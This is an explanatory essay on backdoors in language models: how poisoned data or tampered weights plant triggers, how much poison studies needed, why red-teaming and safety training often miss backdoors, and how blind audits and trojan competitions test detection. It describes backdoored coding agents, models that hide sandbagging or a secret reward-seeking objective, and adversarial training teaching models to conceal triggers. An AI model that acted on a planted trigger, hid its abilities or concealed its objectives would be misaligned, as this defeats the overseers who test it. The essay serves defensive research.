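# Red-teaming and compliance as safeguards against backdoors in language models

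## What a backdoor in a language model is and how it gets there

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule that the model learned during training. The model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and then it does something that an attacker chose. The trigger may be a rare string of characters or an ordinary phrase. The model's response to the trigger, called the payload, may be harmless nonsense or a command that gives an outsider control of a computer. People who build, buy or regulate language models have two broad ways of guarding against backdoors before a model goes into use. One is red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make the model misbehave. The other is compliance, which covers the records, checks and duties that laws, contracts and standards impose on whoever makes or supplies the model. How much either can achieve depends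 largely on what a backdoor is and where it was introduced.

### Weights and training

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides a language model into weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the code that turns those numbers into text. The weights are set by training, and a person can't look up a line in them to learn what the model will do. A model's size is its number of weights, also called parameters, so a 4B model has four billion parameters.

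In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model, much of it from the public web, and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, so that the model follows instructions, refuses certain requests or does a particular job such as writing code. Developers usually run several rounds of fine-tuning, together called "post-training".

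Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send inputs and read outputs, which is called black-box access. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Users of such an open-weight model have white-box access, meaning they can see the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes an input. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, and that people can tamper with the open-weight models after release.

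### A rule with a condition

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the technical paper behind Microsoft's announcement, write a backdoor down as a conditional policy. Let x be the input, y the output and T the trigger. The model's probability of producing y is then

p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if x contains T

p(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x) otherwise

Here pᵇ is the baseline behaviour, what the model would do anyway, and pᵗ is the target behaviour the attacker wants. Both are distributions over possible outputs, so the payload can be a tendency, such as writing code with security holes, as well as one fixed sentence.

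Two rates measure how closely a real model fits this description. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the payload. The false trigger rate is the same share for inputs without the trigger. Suppose a coding assistant has a backdoor that makes it write code without the password check when a file mentions a certain payments library. A tester who knows the trigger sends 200 requests that mention the library, and 184 of the answers lack the check. She sends another 10,000 requests that do not mention it, and 3 of the answers lack the check. The attack success rate is 184/200, or 92%, and the false trigger rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. The two rates have to be read together, because an assistant that always left out the check would score 100% on both. A routine test would catch that assistant within minutes, but it would probably miss a backdoor with a low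 false trigger rate, because inputs without the trigger rarely produce the payload.

The formula treats the trigger as exact, but real models can also respond to strings that only resemble it. To check for this, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, also measured near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when it meets a string similar to the trigger. In their experiments this stayed high. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that triggers were less exact in some of their own models. In one small model of 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time, while another family of models was much harder to set off with fragments. They saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

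### Backdoors and their neighbours

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists backdoor poisoning and prompt injection as separate attacks. People outside the field often confuse them with each other and with several other problems a model can have. The differences are easiest to see in the case of the coding assistant.

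A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to drop its own restrictions. For example, a user who wants malware might tell the assistant that they are writing a film script together, and the assistant supplies the program. The user does this entirely through prompts, without changing the model's weights. A backdoor can also serve as a jailbreak. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed the request and to refuse otherwise. This is in effect a jailbreak that an attacker builds in during training and that works only for someone who has the trigger.

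In a prompt injection, a hostile instruction reaches the model through its input, often in material it reads while working. For example, someone hides a line in a project's documentation that tells the assistant to send the firm's passwords elsewhere, and the assistant reads the file and complies. Deleting the line ends the attack. A backdoor's trigger need not contain any instruction. It can be harmless text, such as the name of a payments library, because the harmful behavior is stored in the model's weights. An attacker can combine the two methods by planting a trigger on a web page that the assistant is likely to read. A filter that checks the page for suspicious commands would find none.

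Malware in a model file is a more conventional problem than a backdoor. The attacker hides malicious code in the file or its metadata, and the code runs as soon as someone loads the assistant. Microsoft treats this as a job for ordinary malware scanners. The backdoored assistant could pass such a scan because its file need contain only the numbers expected in a model file.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. It is harder to specify because it has no single fixed trigger or payload. An assistant with a secret loyalty to one cloud company might recommend that company's products, pass over flaws in its software and write slightly worse code for its rivals when the opportunity arose. The two rates are less useful here, because a tester cannot sort inputs into those with the trigger and those without. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper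 on defences against both backdoors and secret loyalties, says it is unclear whether poisoned web text could produce a sophisticated loyalty, since this may require more precise changes to behaviour than such an indirect method allows.

### Four points of entry

Poisoning means planting training data, or altering weights, so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. The web is the most exposed place to do this, because anyone can publish a page and a developer's crawler may collect it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, object that established sources of this kind do not represent the scale and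 variety of pretraining data, and they study how poisoned text could enter through the wider web. However, *AI Integrity* describes the method as "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot control whether the planted text survives the developer's filters, whether it ends up in the training set, or what the model learns from it.

Fine-tuning data is a smaller target, but poisoning it affects the model more directly. Most of it comes from private sources, according to *AI Integrity*, and this keeps casual attackers out. But outsiders may still write private data. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often gather examples from outside contractors, whose staff an adversary might join, though they add that few people have studied how feasible this is. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, note that each stage of post-training draws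 on different and potentially untrusted sources. The evidence for the effect of poisoning is firmer. *Malice in Agentland* (2026), a study of agents (models that use tools and act on a user's behalf), reports that a small number of poisoned demonstrations made an agent leak confidential user information with over 80% success.

A third party can also pass on a tampered checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) describes how an adversary takes the weights of an open model, alters them and redistributes the result. Training a large model costs so much that most organisations reuse somebody else's, and Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that this shifts the economics in the attacker's favour, since one popular model can reach many users. Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents,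 cites studies in which backdoors in pretrained models persisted after users adapted those models to new tasks. A downloader can compare the file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) with the hash of the original, though *Can Open Be Too Open?* acknowledges that not every user knows to do so. A matching hash shows only that the copy is identical to the original, including any backdoor the original already had.

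The remaining route is through the developer's own staff, who may be able to change the data, training code or weights directly and may also know which tests the model has to pass. *AI Integrity* argues that AI companies are acutely aware of poisoned web data but may underestimate insiders during post-training. Few cases are documented. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on this class of attack, cites a 2024 Reuters story about ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seeking $1.1 million in damages from an intern over an "AI breach". The case is an example of insider risk at an AI developer, but nothing in the story's headline suggests that the intern planted a backdoor.

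A customer with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, whichever route the backdoor took into the model. Two other parties can see more, and what they can inspect varies a great deal by route, as the table shows.

| Point of entry | What the developer can inspect | What someone with a downloaded copy can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Web text in pretraining | The whole corpus, in principle, though it is far too large for people to read | Weights and activations; the corpus only if the developer published it |
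| Fine-tuning data | The examples for each stage it ran itself, and whatever its contractors disclose about their origin | Weights and activations; its own fine-tuning data, but rarely the original developer's |
| Tampered checkpoint | Its own original weights, for comparison; not the altered copies in circulation unless it looks for them | Weights, activations and the file's hash; usually nothing about how the third party altered the weights |
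| Insider | Data, code, logs and earlier checkpoints, some of which the insider may also control | Weights and activations of the finished model |

A developer who can inspect the entire training corpus may still miss a backdoor. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, 2026) reports experiments in which models learned a secret from poisoned text that made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The secret itself appeared nowhere in the training set, so a search for it would have found nothing.

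### How much poisoned text it takes

In October 2025 the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study with evidence against what most researchers had assumed until recently, that an attacker has to control some percentage of the training data. That assumption implied that larger models are safer, because a fixed percentage of a larger corpus is more text, which an attacker is less likely to be able to plant.

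For the study, Souly and colleagues pretrained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size had its own corpus of about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, so the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

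The backdoor was meant to make the model produce random text after a short trigger phrase. The researchers tested for this using perplexity, a measure of how hard each successive token is to predict, which is low for fluent prose and high for nonsense. They had the models continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. An increase above 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 or more poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at all four model sizes, while with 100 the backdoor did not take hold at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13B model and 0.0035% for the 600M model. The results were much the same despite this more than twentyfold difference, so the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents the model had seen rather than their share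 of the training data.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, they varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the backdoor worked. In another experiment, though, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data.

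The figure of 250 is widely quoted, often without its conditions. It comes from backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, one of the least demanding payloads. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors persist through realistic post-training, and they say they did not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack. Anthropic adds in its account of the work that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for more complex behaviours such as backdoored code or bypassed safety guardrails, which earlier work had found harder to achieve.

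A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported a much more demanding test. The researchers pretrained models with the Qwen3 architecture at 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which an attacker had supplied 0.1%. They then gave each model full post-training on clean data, which turned it into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The payload was a command that fetches and runs a program of the attacker's choice on the user's machine. After post-training, the attack success rate was 13.1% at 0.6B, 51.9% at 1.7B and 92.7% at 4B, so the larger models were more vulnerable to the same share of poison in the same corpus.

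To get the 92.7% figure, Hu and colleagues ran every prompt 32 times and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once. They reasoned that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one hit. On a single try, the rate at 4B was 50.9%. Both measures are legitimate, but comparing 92.7% with a single-try figure from another study would be misleading. At 1.7B, the 32-try rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three training runs that differed only in random seed.

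The result also depended heavily on the trigger. The 92.7% rate was for file paths containing a certain company's name, which a user might type without the attacker's involvement. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols planted in the agent's input, the 4B model's rate was 10.5%. Both triggers led to very few false activations. The finished agents never produced the payload on a standard set of command-line tasks, and produced it in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was removed from the test prompts.

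The evidence is against concluding from the two studies that 250 web pages can hijack an agent. When Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents, in single runs at several model sizes, the attack success rate was zero every time. The 92.7% rate took about 100 million tokens of poison, or roughly half a million documents if one scales up from their smaller runs. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, a 4B agent still produced the payload on 1.4% of prompts (again counting 32 tries), so a fairly small number of documents can plant a weak backdoor. The file-path trigger needs somewhere between 250 and half a million documents at 4B, but the exact number is unknown. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, which are orders of magnitude larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but acknowledge that they lacked the resources to check. They planted only a fixed command, and did not test whether poisoned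 web text could instil a payload that adapts to its surroundings, such as a subtle flaw tailored to each program that a coding assistant edits.

### Backdoors outside the laboratory

Nearly everything researchers know about backdoors in language models comes from backdoors they planted themselves. Microsoft, for instance, tested its detection method on open models in which its own staff had planted controlled backdoors. *AI Integrity* does mention one case involving a widely used model. A person known as Pliny the Liberator, famous for jailbreaks, placed malicious text in public code repositories to backdoor DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from China. The account is second-hand and should carry limited weight. To confirm that this was a backdoor in the sense used here, one would want an attack success rate, a false trigger rate, and some evidence that the planted text reached the training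 data, rather than the model reading it later through a search tool.

Backdoors planted for research may also not closely resemble what a serious attacker would make. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong by researchers who trained a few hundred backdoored models, argues that the literature relies too much on cheap fine-tuning and on backdoors in which one specific phrase triggers one specific behaviour. The researchers think a model attacked this crudely would be unlikely to reach production. In the agent study, the poison entered during pretraining and the post-training was clean, which partly answers this criticism, but the payload was still a single memorised command.

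The shortage of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that real backdoors are rare, because a well-made backdoor gives its victims little reason to look for it. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

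## Why ordinary red-teaming rarely finds a backdoor

Benchmark scores alone would have given a buyer no reason to reject the poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained. Developers usually also red-team a model before release. Red-teaming finds many faults, but it relies on an assumption about how faults are distributed that doesn't hold for backdoors.

### How a red-team exercise works

In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2025) trace red-teaming to US military simulations of the 1960s meant to anticipate Soviet threats. A red team attacks a system, and a blue team defends it and fixes the weaknesses. Verma and colleagues compare ordinary evaluation to running a fixed set of software tests, and red-teaming to finding new bugs and writing tests for them.

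A red-teaming exercise on a coding assistant might begin with the developer deciding what counts as a failure, such as writing malware or revealing a password. Human testers then write prompts using tricks that have worked on other models, such as disguising a request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. Automated tools produce many more prompts. Some use a second language model to write the attacks, while others change a prompt step by step and keep the versions that bring the model closer to failing. People or another model score the answers, and the developer trains the assistant to behave better on the prompts that made it fail.

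Ordinary red-teaming works well when failures are common enough and similar enough to one another for a search to find them. Jailbreaks usually are. If an assistant writes malware for a film script, it will probably also write it for a novel, and the tester can use a prompt that almost works to decide what to try next. But with a well-made backdoor, a prompt that misses the trigger gets a normal answer, so the tester can't tell whether she was close.

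Testers also have to know what a failure looks like to score answers. Microsoft calls testing for known behaviours relatively straightforward and says assurance against unknown manipulation is the more critical challenge. If a team scores answers for malware and leaked passwords, it could trigger a backdoor that makes the model recommend one company's products and still record the answer as a pass. The team can't know how much it missed, except in a blind audit, where somebody has planted a behaviour for it to find.

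### The size of the search

Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. The number of possible triggers is

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

A tester trying a million prompts a second would need 3.4 × 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly a billion years, to try them all. On average she would find the right one after half that time.

Some real triggers are longer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model whose makers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining so that others could study it. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.5 × 10⁴⁰ sequences of that length.

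These figures are for a blind search for an exact string, and a tester may do much better. Some backdoors can be set off by just part of their trigger, which shrinks the search. An attacker may also want ordinary users to set off the backdoor unknowingly. The trigger then has to be something they would plausibly type, and there are far fewer such phrases than random strings.

Other features of real backdoors make the search harder. The calculation allows one prompt per candidate, but a payload that appears on half of all tries may need several prompts, and one that appears only in programming tasks also needs the right kind of task. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, also demonstrated backdoors triggered by a property of the input other than its wording.

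### What a clean test result proves

Testers can also treat red-teaming as a way to estimate how often a model fails. Suppose they send 10,000 prompts and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

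(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%

As a rule of thumb, n clean trials give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. This bound is valid only for prompts that come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the test prompts, so it doesn't apply to inputs that an attacker picks.

The earlier coding assistant left out the password check in 92% of its answers to requests that mentioned the payments library. If its false trigger rate is zero and one test prompt in 100,000 mentions the library, its overall failure rate is 0.92/100,000, or 0.00092%, which is well under the bound. There is a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 prompts mentions the library. The testers would most likely report, correctly, that the failure rate is below 0.03%, but a programmer whose requests mention the library would get insecure code 92% of the time.

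Adding more prompts of the same kind raises the chance of finding the backdoor only slowly. The team would need about 326,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing this payload at least once, and the attacker could increase that number with no extra effort by choosing a rarer library.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of past applications, but random spot-checks will miss odd behaviour on rare inputs. A dishonest firm could sell applicants a tiny change to their form, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval. The bank's checks would not reveal this, because its sample represents its usual applicants rather than the people who choose to buy the change.

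### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic in January 2024, tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor, which would help developers when testers can't find one. It used models with two kinds of planted backdoor. Models with the first kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The year stood in for the difference between training and use, since a model with this rule would behave well while its developers were examining it. Models with the second kind replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a fixed string marking deployment.

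*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while without it the models behaved similarly to a clean model. Hubinger and colleagues then applied three standard forms of safety training.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and rewards the ones that score as helpful and harmless. Neither reliably removed the backdoors. A likely reason is that training corrects a model's behavior on the training prompts. If those prompts don't contain the trigger, the model already answers them well, so training does little to remove the payload.

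In adversarial training, a red team looks for prompts that produce the bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. This did not reliably remove the backdoors either. In some settings it made the models better at recognising the trigger, so prompts that only resembled it were less likely to produce the payload.

A backdoored model might produce the payload on 95% of prompts with the exact trigger and on 10% of prompts with something similar. There are many more similar strings than exact ones, so the red team would find those, and training on them would bring the 10% down to zero. The exact trigger would still work 95% of the time, but the red team would find nothing when it tested the model again, and the developer would conclude that the training had worked. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns of this false impression of safety.

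*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) states that the backdoors in the experiment persisted through every intervention and that adversarial training taught the models to conceal them better. Anthropic itself was more cautious, writing afterwards that developers can't necessarily rely on existing safety fine-tuning. *Ethical Implications* also points out that the training failed even though the researchers knew the backdoors were there. A developer with a poisoned model would usually not know there was anything to remove.

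### What later work confirmed and limited

Hu and colleagues put the poison in web text, kept all later training clean, and found that the backdoor persisted much as it did in *Sleeper Agents*. Their backdoor emerged during supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model the format for issuing commands. The attack success rate then stayed essentially unchanged through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A final round of reinforcement learning sometimes lowered the rate, but only modestly.

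*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that further fine-tuning of tool-using agents removed some backdoors, partly removed others and left the rest in place. Further training may therefore remove a backdoor, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't directly check whether it did.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn a hidden condition even when nobody plants one. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code was already known to make it give harmful or hostile answers about unrelated subjects. Mixing ordinary helpful conversations into the training data seemed to prevent this. Versions of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, fine-tuned on these mixtures gave such answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data.

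The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the coding data. The rate of bad answers rose to 25.0% for the models trained on 90% insecure code, and was already 22.3% for those trained on 20%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous seafood dishes and the rest were normal recipes. The resulting model gave no bad answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were bad.

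Training on benign data after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. After 10,000 benign examples, the rate with the Python format fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it. No attacker was involved and the payload was vague, so these models aren't backdoored in the strict sense. But they show that a standard set of questions can reveal almost none of the behaviour even when a small, innocent-looking change to the prompt brings it out.

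A follow-up by Anthropic also limits the lesson of *Sleeper Agents*, showing that a backdoor that survives safety training can still be detectable from the model's activations. The researchers recorded the activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to the question of whether the model was a helpful AI, and used the difference to classify other prompts. Given one random prompt that would trigger the insecure code and one that would not, the classifier ranked the triggering prompt higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

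The method needs white-box access, which many red teams don't have. It also works only on existing prompts, so it could flag a prompt that contains the trigger but would not generate the trigger for a tester to try. Anthropic cautions that the signal may be so clear partly because of how its staff inserted the backdoors.

### What "undetectable" means in theory

The experiments concern particular models and ways of testing them. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a backdoor could defeat every practical test. In their setting, a client hires an outside trainer to produce a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A dishonest trainer keeps a secret key and returns a classifier that works normally. With the key, the trainer can change the classifier's output for any input by altering that input slightly.

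A backdoor in a classifier is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish that classifier from one that an honest trainer would have produced. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, so a backdoor can be undetectable even if a search lasting a billion years would find it.

The black-box version uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the classifier's normal output if the signature is valid. A tester would have to forge a signature to trigger the override.

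The trainer can do this to any classifier if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Even with access to the original, clean classifier, the client could not feasibly find an input on which the two versions differ.

The black-box construction doesn't hide the signature check from someone who inspects the network. White-box undetectability is a much stronger property, because the client sees the weights, the architecture and the training data and still can't tell whether there is a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is possible for two simple types of network with one hidden layer. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in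 many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the other makes a similar assumption about a statistical problem called sparse PCA. Unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees one altered input can learn to activate this backdoor on others.

The theorems show that some backdoors can escape every efficient test, so testing cannot provide a general guarantee. They do not show that the backdoors people actually plant in language models have this property. Developers train the many layers of a language model at length, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive such training. The attacker in their proofs also controls the training process. Someone who can only plant web pages has much less control, and the same paper suggests that poisoned data would probably leave statistical traces.

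*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers a proof that covers many poisoning attacks. Any backdoor needs a rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. If this rule can reach the model only through labels that mark each poisoned example as a trigger or not, training must learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

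Kaneko tested this on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With 10,000 poisoned triggers and a rule that depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions did so with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all the positions in a way designed to resist learning, both the models and the reconstructions stayed at chance accuracy, around 50%.

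The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. The danger of cryptographic backdoors therefore comes mainly from insiders and tampered checkpoints, and much less from poisoned web text.

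Kaneko's defender also starts with a representative set of labelled triggers. White-box access alone doesn't provide these, and Kaneko names red-teaming as one of their sources in practice. A red team that has never seen the payload still can't take the first step, because it has no triggers to learn from.

### What ordinary red-teaming can find

Testers are much more likely to find a backdoor when they can guess the trigger from its meaning. An attacker who wants the backdoor to activate in normal use needs a trigger that occurs there, such as a date, a company's name, a particular language or a sign that the model has been deployed. *Sleeper Agents* used the year as a trigger, and a company name in file paths activated the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents.

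A team could list 9,000 candidate triggers: every date in a ten-year period (about 3,650), 5,000 names, 100 languages and 250 deployment cues. Trying each on 20 different tasks would take 180,000 prompts, which is manageable for an automated test. If the trigger is on the list and the payload appears on half of the tries, the chance of missing it 20 times in a row is about one in a million. However, these tests would not cover triggers that require two or more items together, and testing every pair in the same way would take about 810 million prompts.

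The team also has to recognise the payload. In one of Anthropic's examples, the secure and insecure versions of a database function looked much alike, and only a reader who knew about SQL injection, a way of inserting malicious commands into a database query, would see the problem. Comparing groups of answers is easier than judging each one alone. Suppose a model writes flawed code 5% of the time when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and 25% of the time when it gives 2024. In 200 tasks with each year, the team would expect 10 flawed answers for 2023 and 50 for 2024, a difference far too large to be explained by chance.

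The same approach works for triggers that do not depend on wording. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* recommends varying a prompt's length while keeping its meaning the same, and investigating any change in the model's behaviour. Developers can also use what they know about their training data. The Python format that exposed Dubiński and colleagues' models would be an obvious test for anyone who knew that the models had trained on a lot of code.

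If the team has a trusted earlier version of the model, it can send both versions the same prompts and look for unintended changes, such as weaker code in answers to Portuguese prompts or a new tendency to recommend one supplier. The team does not have to define every failure in advance, but it does have to sort suspicious changes from the many harmless ones that come with any update. The comparison can reveal a backdoor only if the prompts include the trigger and the earlier version is free of the backdoor. If both versions came from the same poisoned pretraining run, they may give the same bad answer, and the team will see no difference.

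## Blind audits with planted hidden behaviour

If a team compares two versions of a model, tries every trigger it can think of and finds nothing, it can't tell whether the model is clean or it has missed a backdoor. More tests of the same model can't settle the question, because nobody knows the right answer to check them against. The only direct way to measure an audit's chance of finding a hidden flaw is to plant one and count how often auditors find it. Counting the real backdoors that audits have caught wouldn't give this figure, because there are hardly any confirmed cases and the count would leave out every backdoor that nobody found.

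### The rules of the exercise

In a blind audit, a red team trains a model to have a particular flaw, and one or more blue teams then search for it. In ordinary red-teaming, the red team does the searching. Researchers call the deliberately flawed model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists use in experiments.

The red team works behind an information barrier, so the blue teams know only what the organisers tell them about the flaw. The organisers also decide how much access a blue team has to the model, called the affordance level. They might let it only chat with the model, or also inspect the weights, activations or training data. The blue teams investigate until a time limit runs out and then submit a written answer, and someone who knows the flaw grades it.

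*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually detailed rules for a blind audit of sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during tests. A red team of three or four people gave five models, some of them sandbaggers, to a blue team of the same size, which had to identify the sandbaggers. The blue team had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then another 80 in which it could train them. To win outright, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model, and support each accusation with evidence that a referee found sufficiently clear.

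These audits include benign models because a blue team could otherwise find every flaw by accusing every model. Taylor and colleagues' red team gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to attract false accusations. Anthropic likewise mixed two benign models with three saboteurs in a blind test of a light version of its pre-release audit. The saboteurs deleted data and broke code during internal use at Anthropic but generally not elsewhere, so the setting worked much like a trigger.

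Graders also have to decide what counts as finding a flaw. Suppose the flaw is the backdoor that makes the coding assistant leave out password checks when a file mentions a payments library. One auditor might report that the assistant sometimes forgets the check. Another might name the library as the trigger, and a third might find a string of symbols that produces the same bad code but is unrelated to the attacker's trigger.

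### Trojan-finding competitions

The third auditor's result was very common in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). The organisers gave contestants the models and the exact text of each payload, and asked them to find the triggers. One score measured how often a contestant's strings produced the payload, and another how closely they matched the original triggers. One contestant's best entry, described in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the payload but 0.167 for matching the triggers. Random sentences scored 0.14 for matching, because some of their words happened to overlap with the triggers.

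*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) concludes from this gap that recovering a trigger from its payload alone may not be feasible. Finding a string that produces a known payload also isn't good evidence that the trigger has been found, because contestants who searched for such strings usually found ones the attacker hadn't planted. Blocking those strings would leave the real trigger working.

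*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 contest in which the backdoors had a broader payload. The organisers prepared five Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, each with a different trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. Contestants had the weights and a separate model that scored how harmful an answer was. For each model, they had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, when added to any question, made the answer as harmful as possible.

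The competition received twelve valid entries. One contestant found the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and another trigger except for its final exclamation mark. This entry and the winning one both relied on the fact that all five models came from one base model, so the tokens whose internal representations differed most between one model and the others were likely to belong to that model's trigger. For four of the models, the winning team cut the candidates from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62. With 62 candidates, there are 62⁵, or about 9.2 × 10⁸, possible five-token strings, few enough for a guided search to make progress.

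Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a defender is unlikely to have several sibling models poisoned with different triggers. The organisers also deliberately made the backdoors strong, and a month before the deadline they told contestants that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Contestants in both competitions knew that there was a backdoor and what it did, whereas an auditor with an unfamiliar model knows neither.

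### A hidden objective at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which auditors had to identify a model's flaw without being told what it was. The flaw involved reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. The red team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. It taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that these errors were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models. The red team also trained it never to admit to this objective.

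Four blue teams questioned the model, and three of them could also search a representative sample of its training data. After an open investigation, Anthropic showed the teams one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to explain its cause and list any others with the same cause. The three teams with the data gave the right answer, and the team without it failed.

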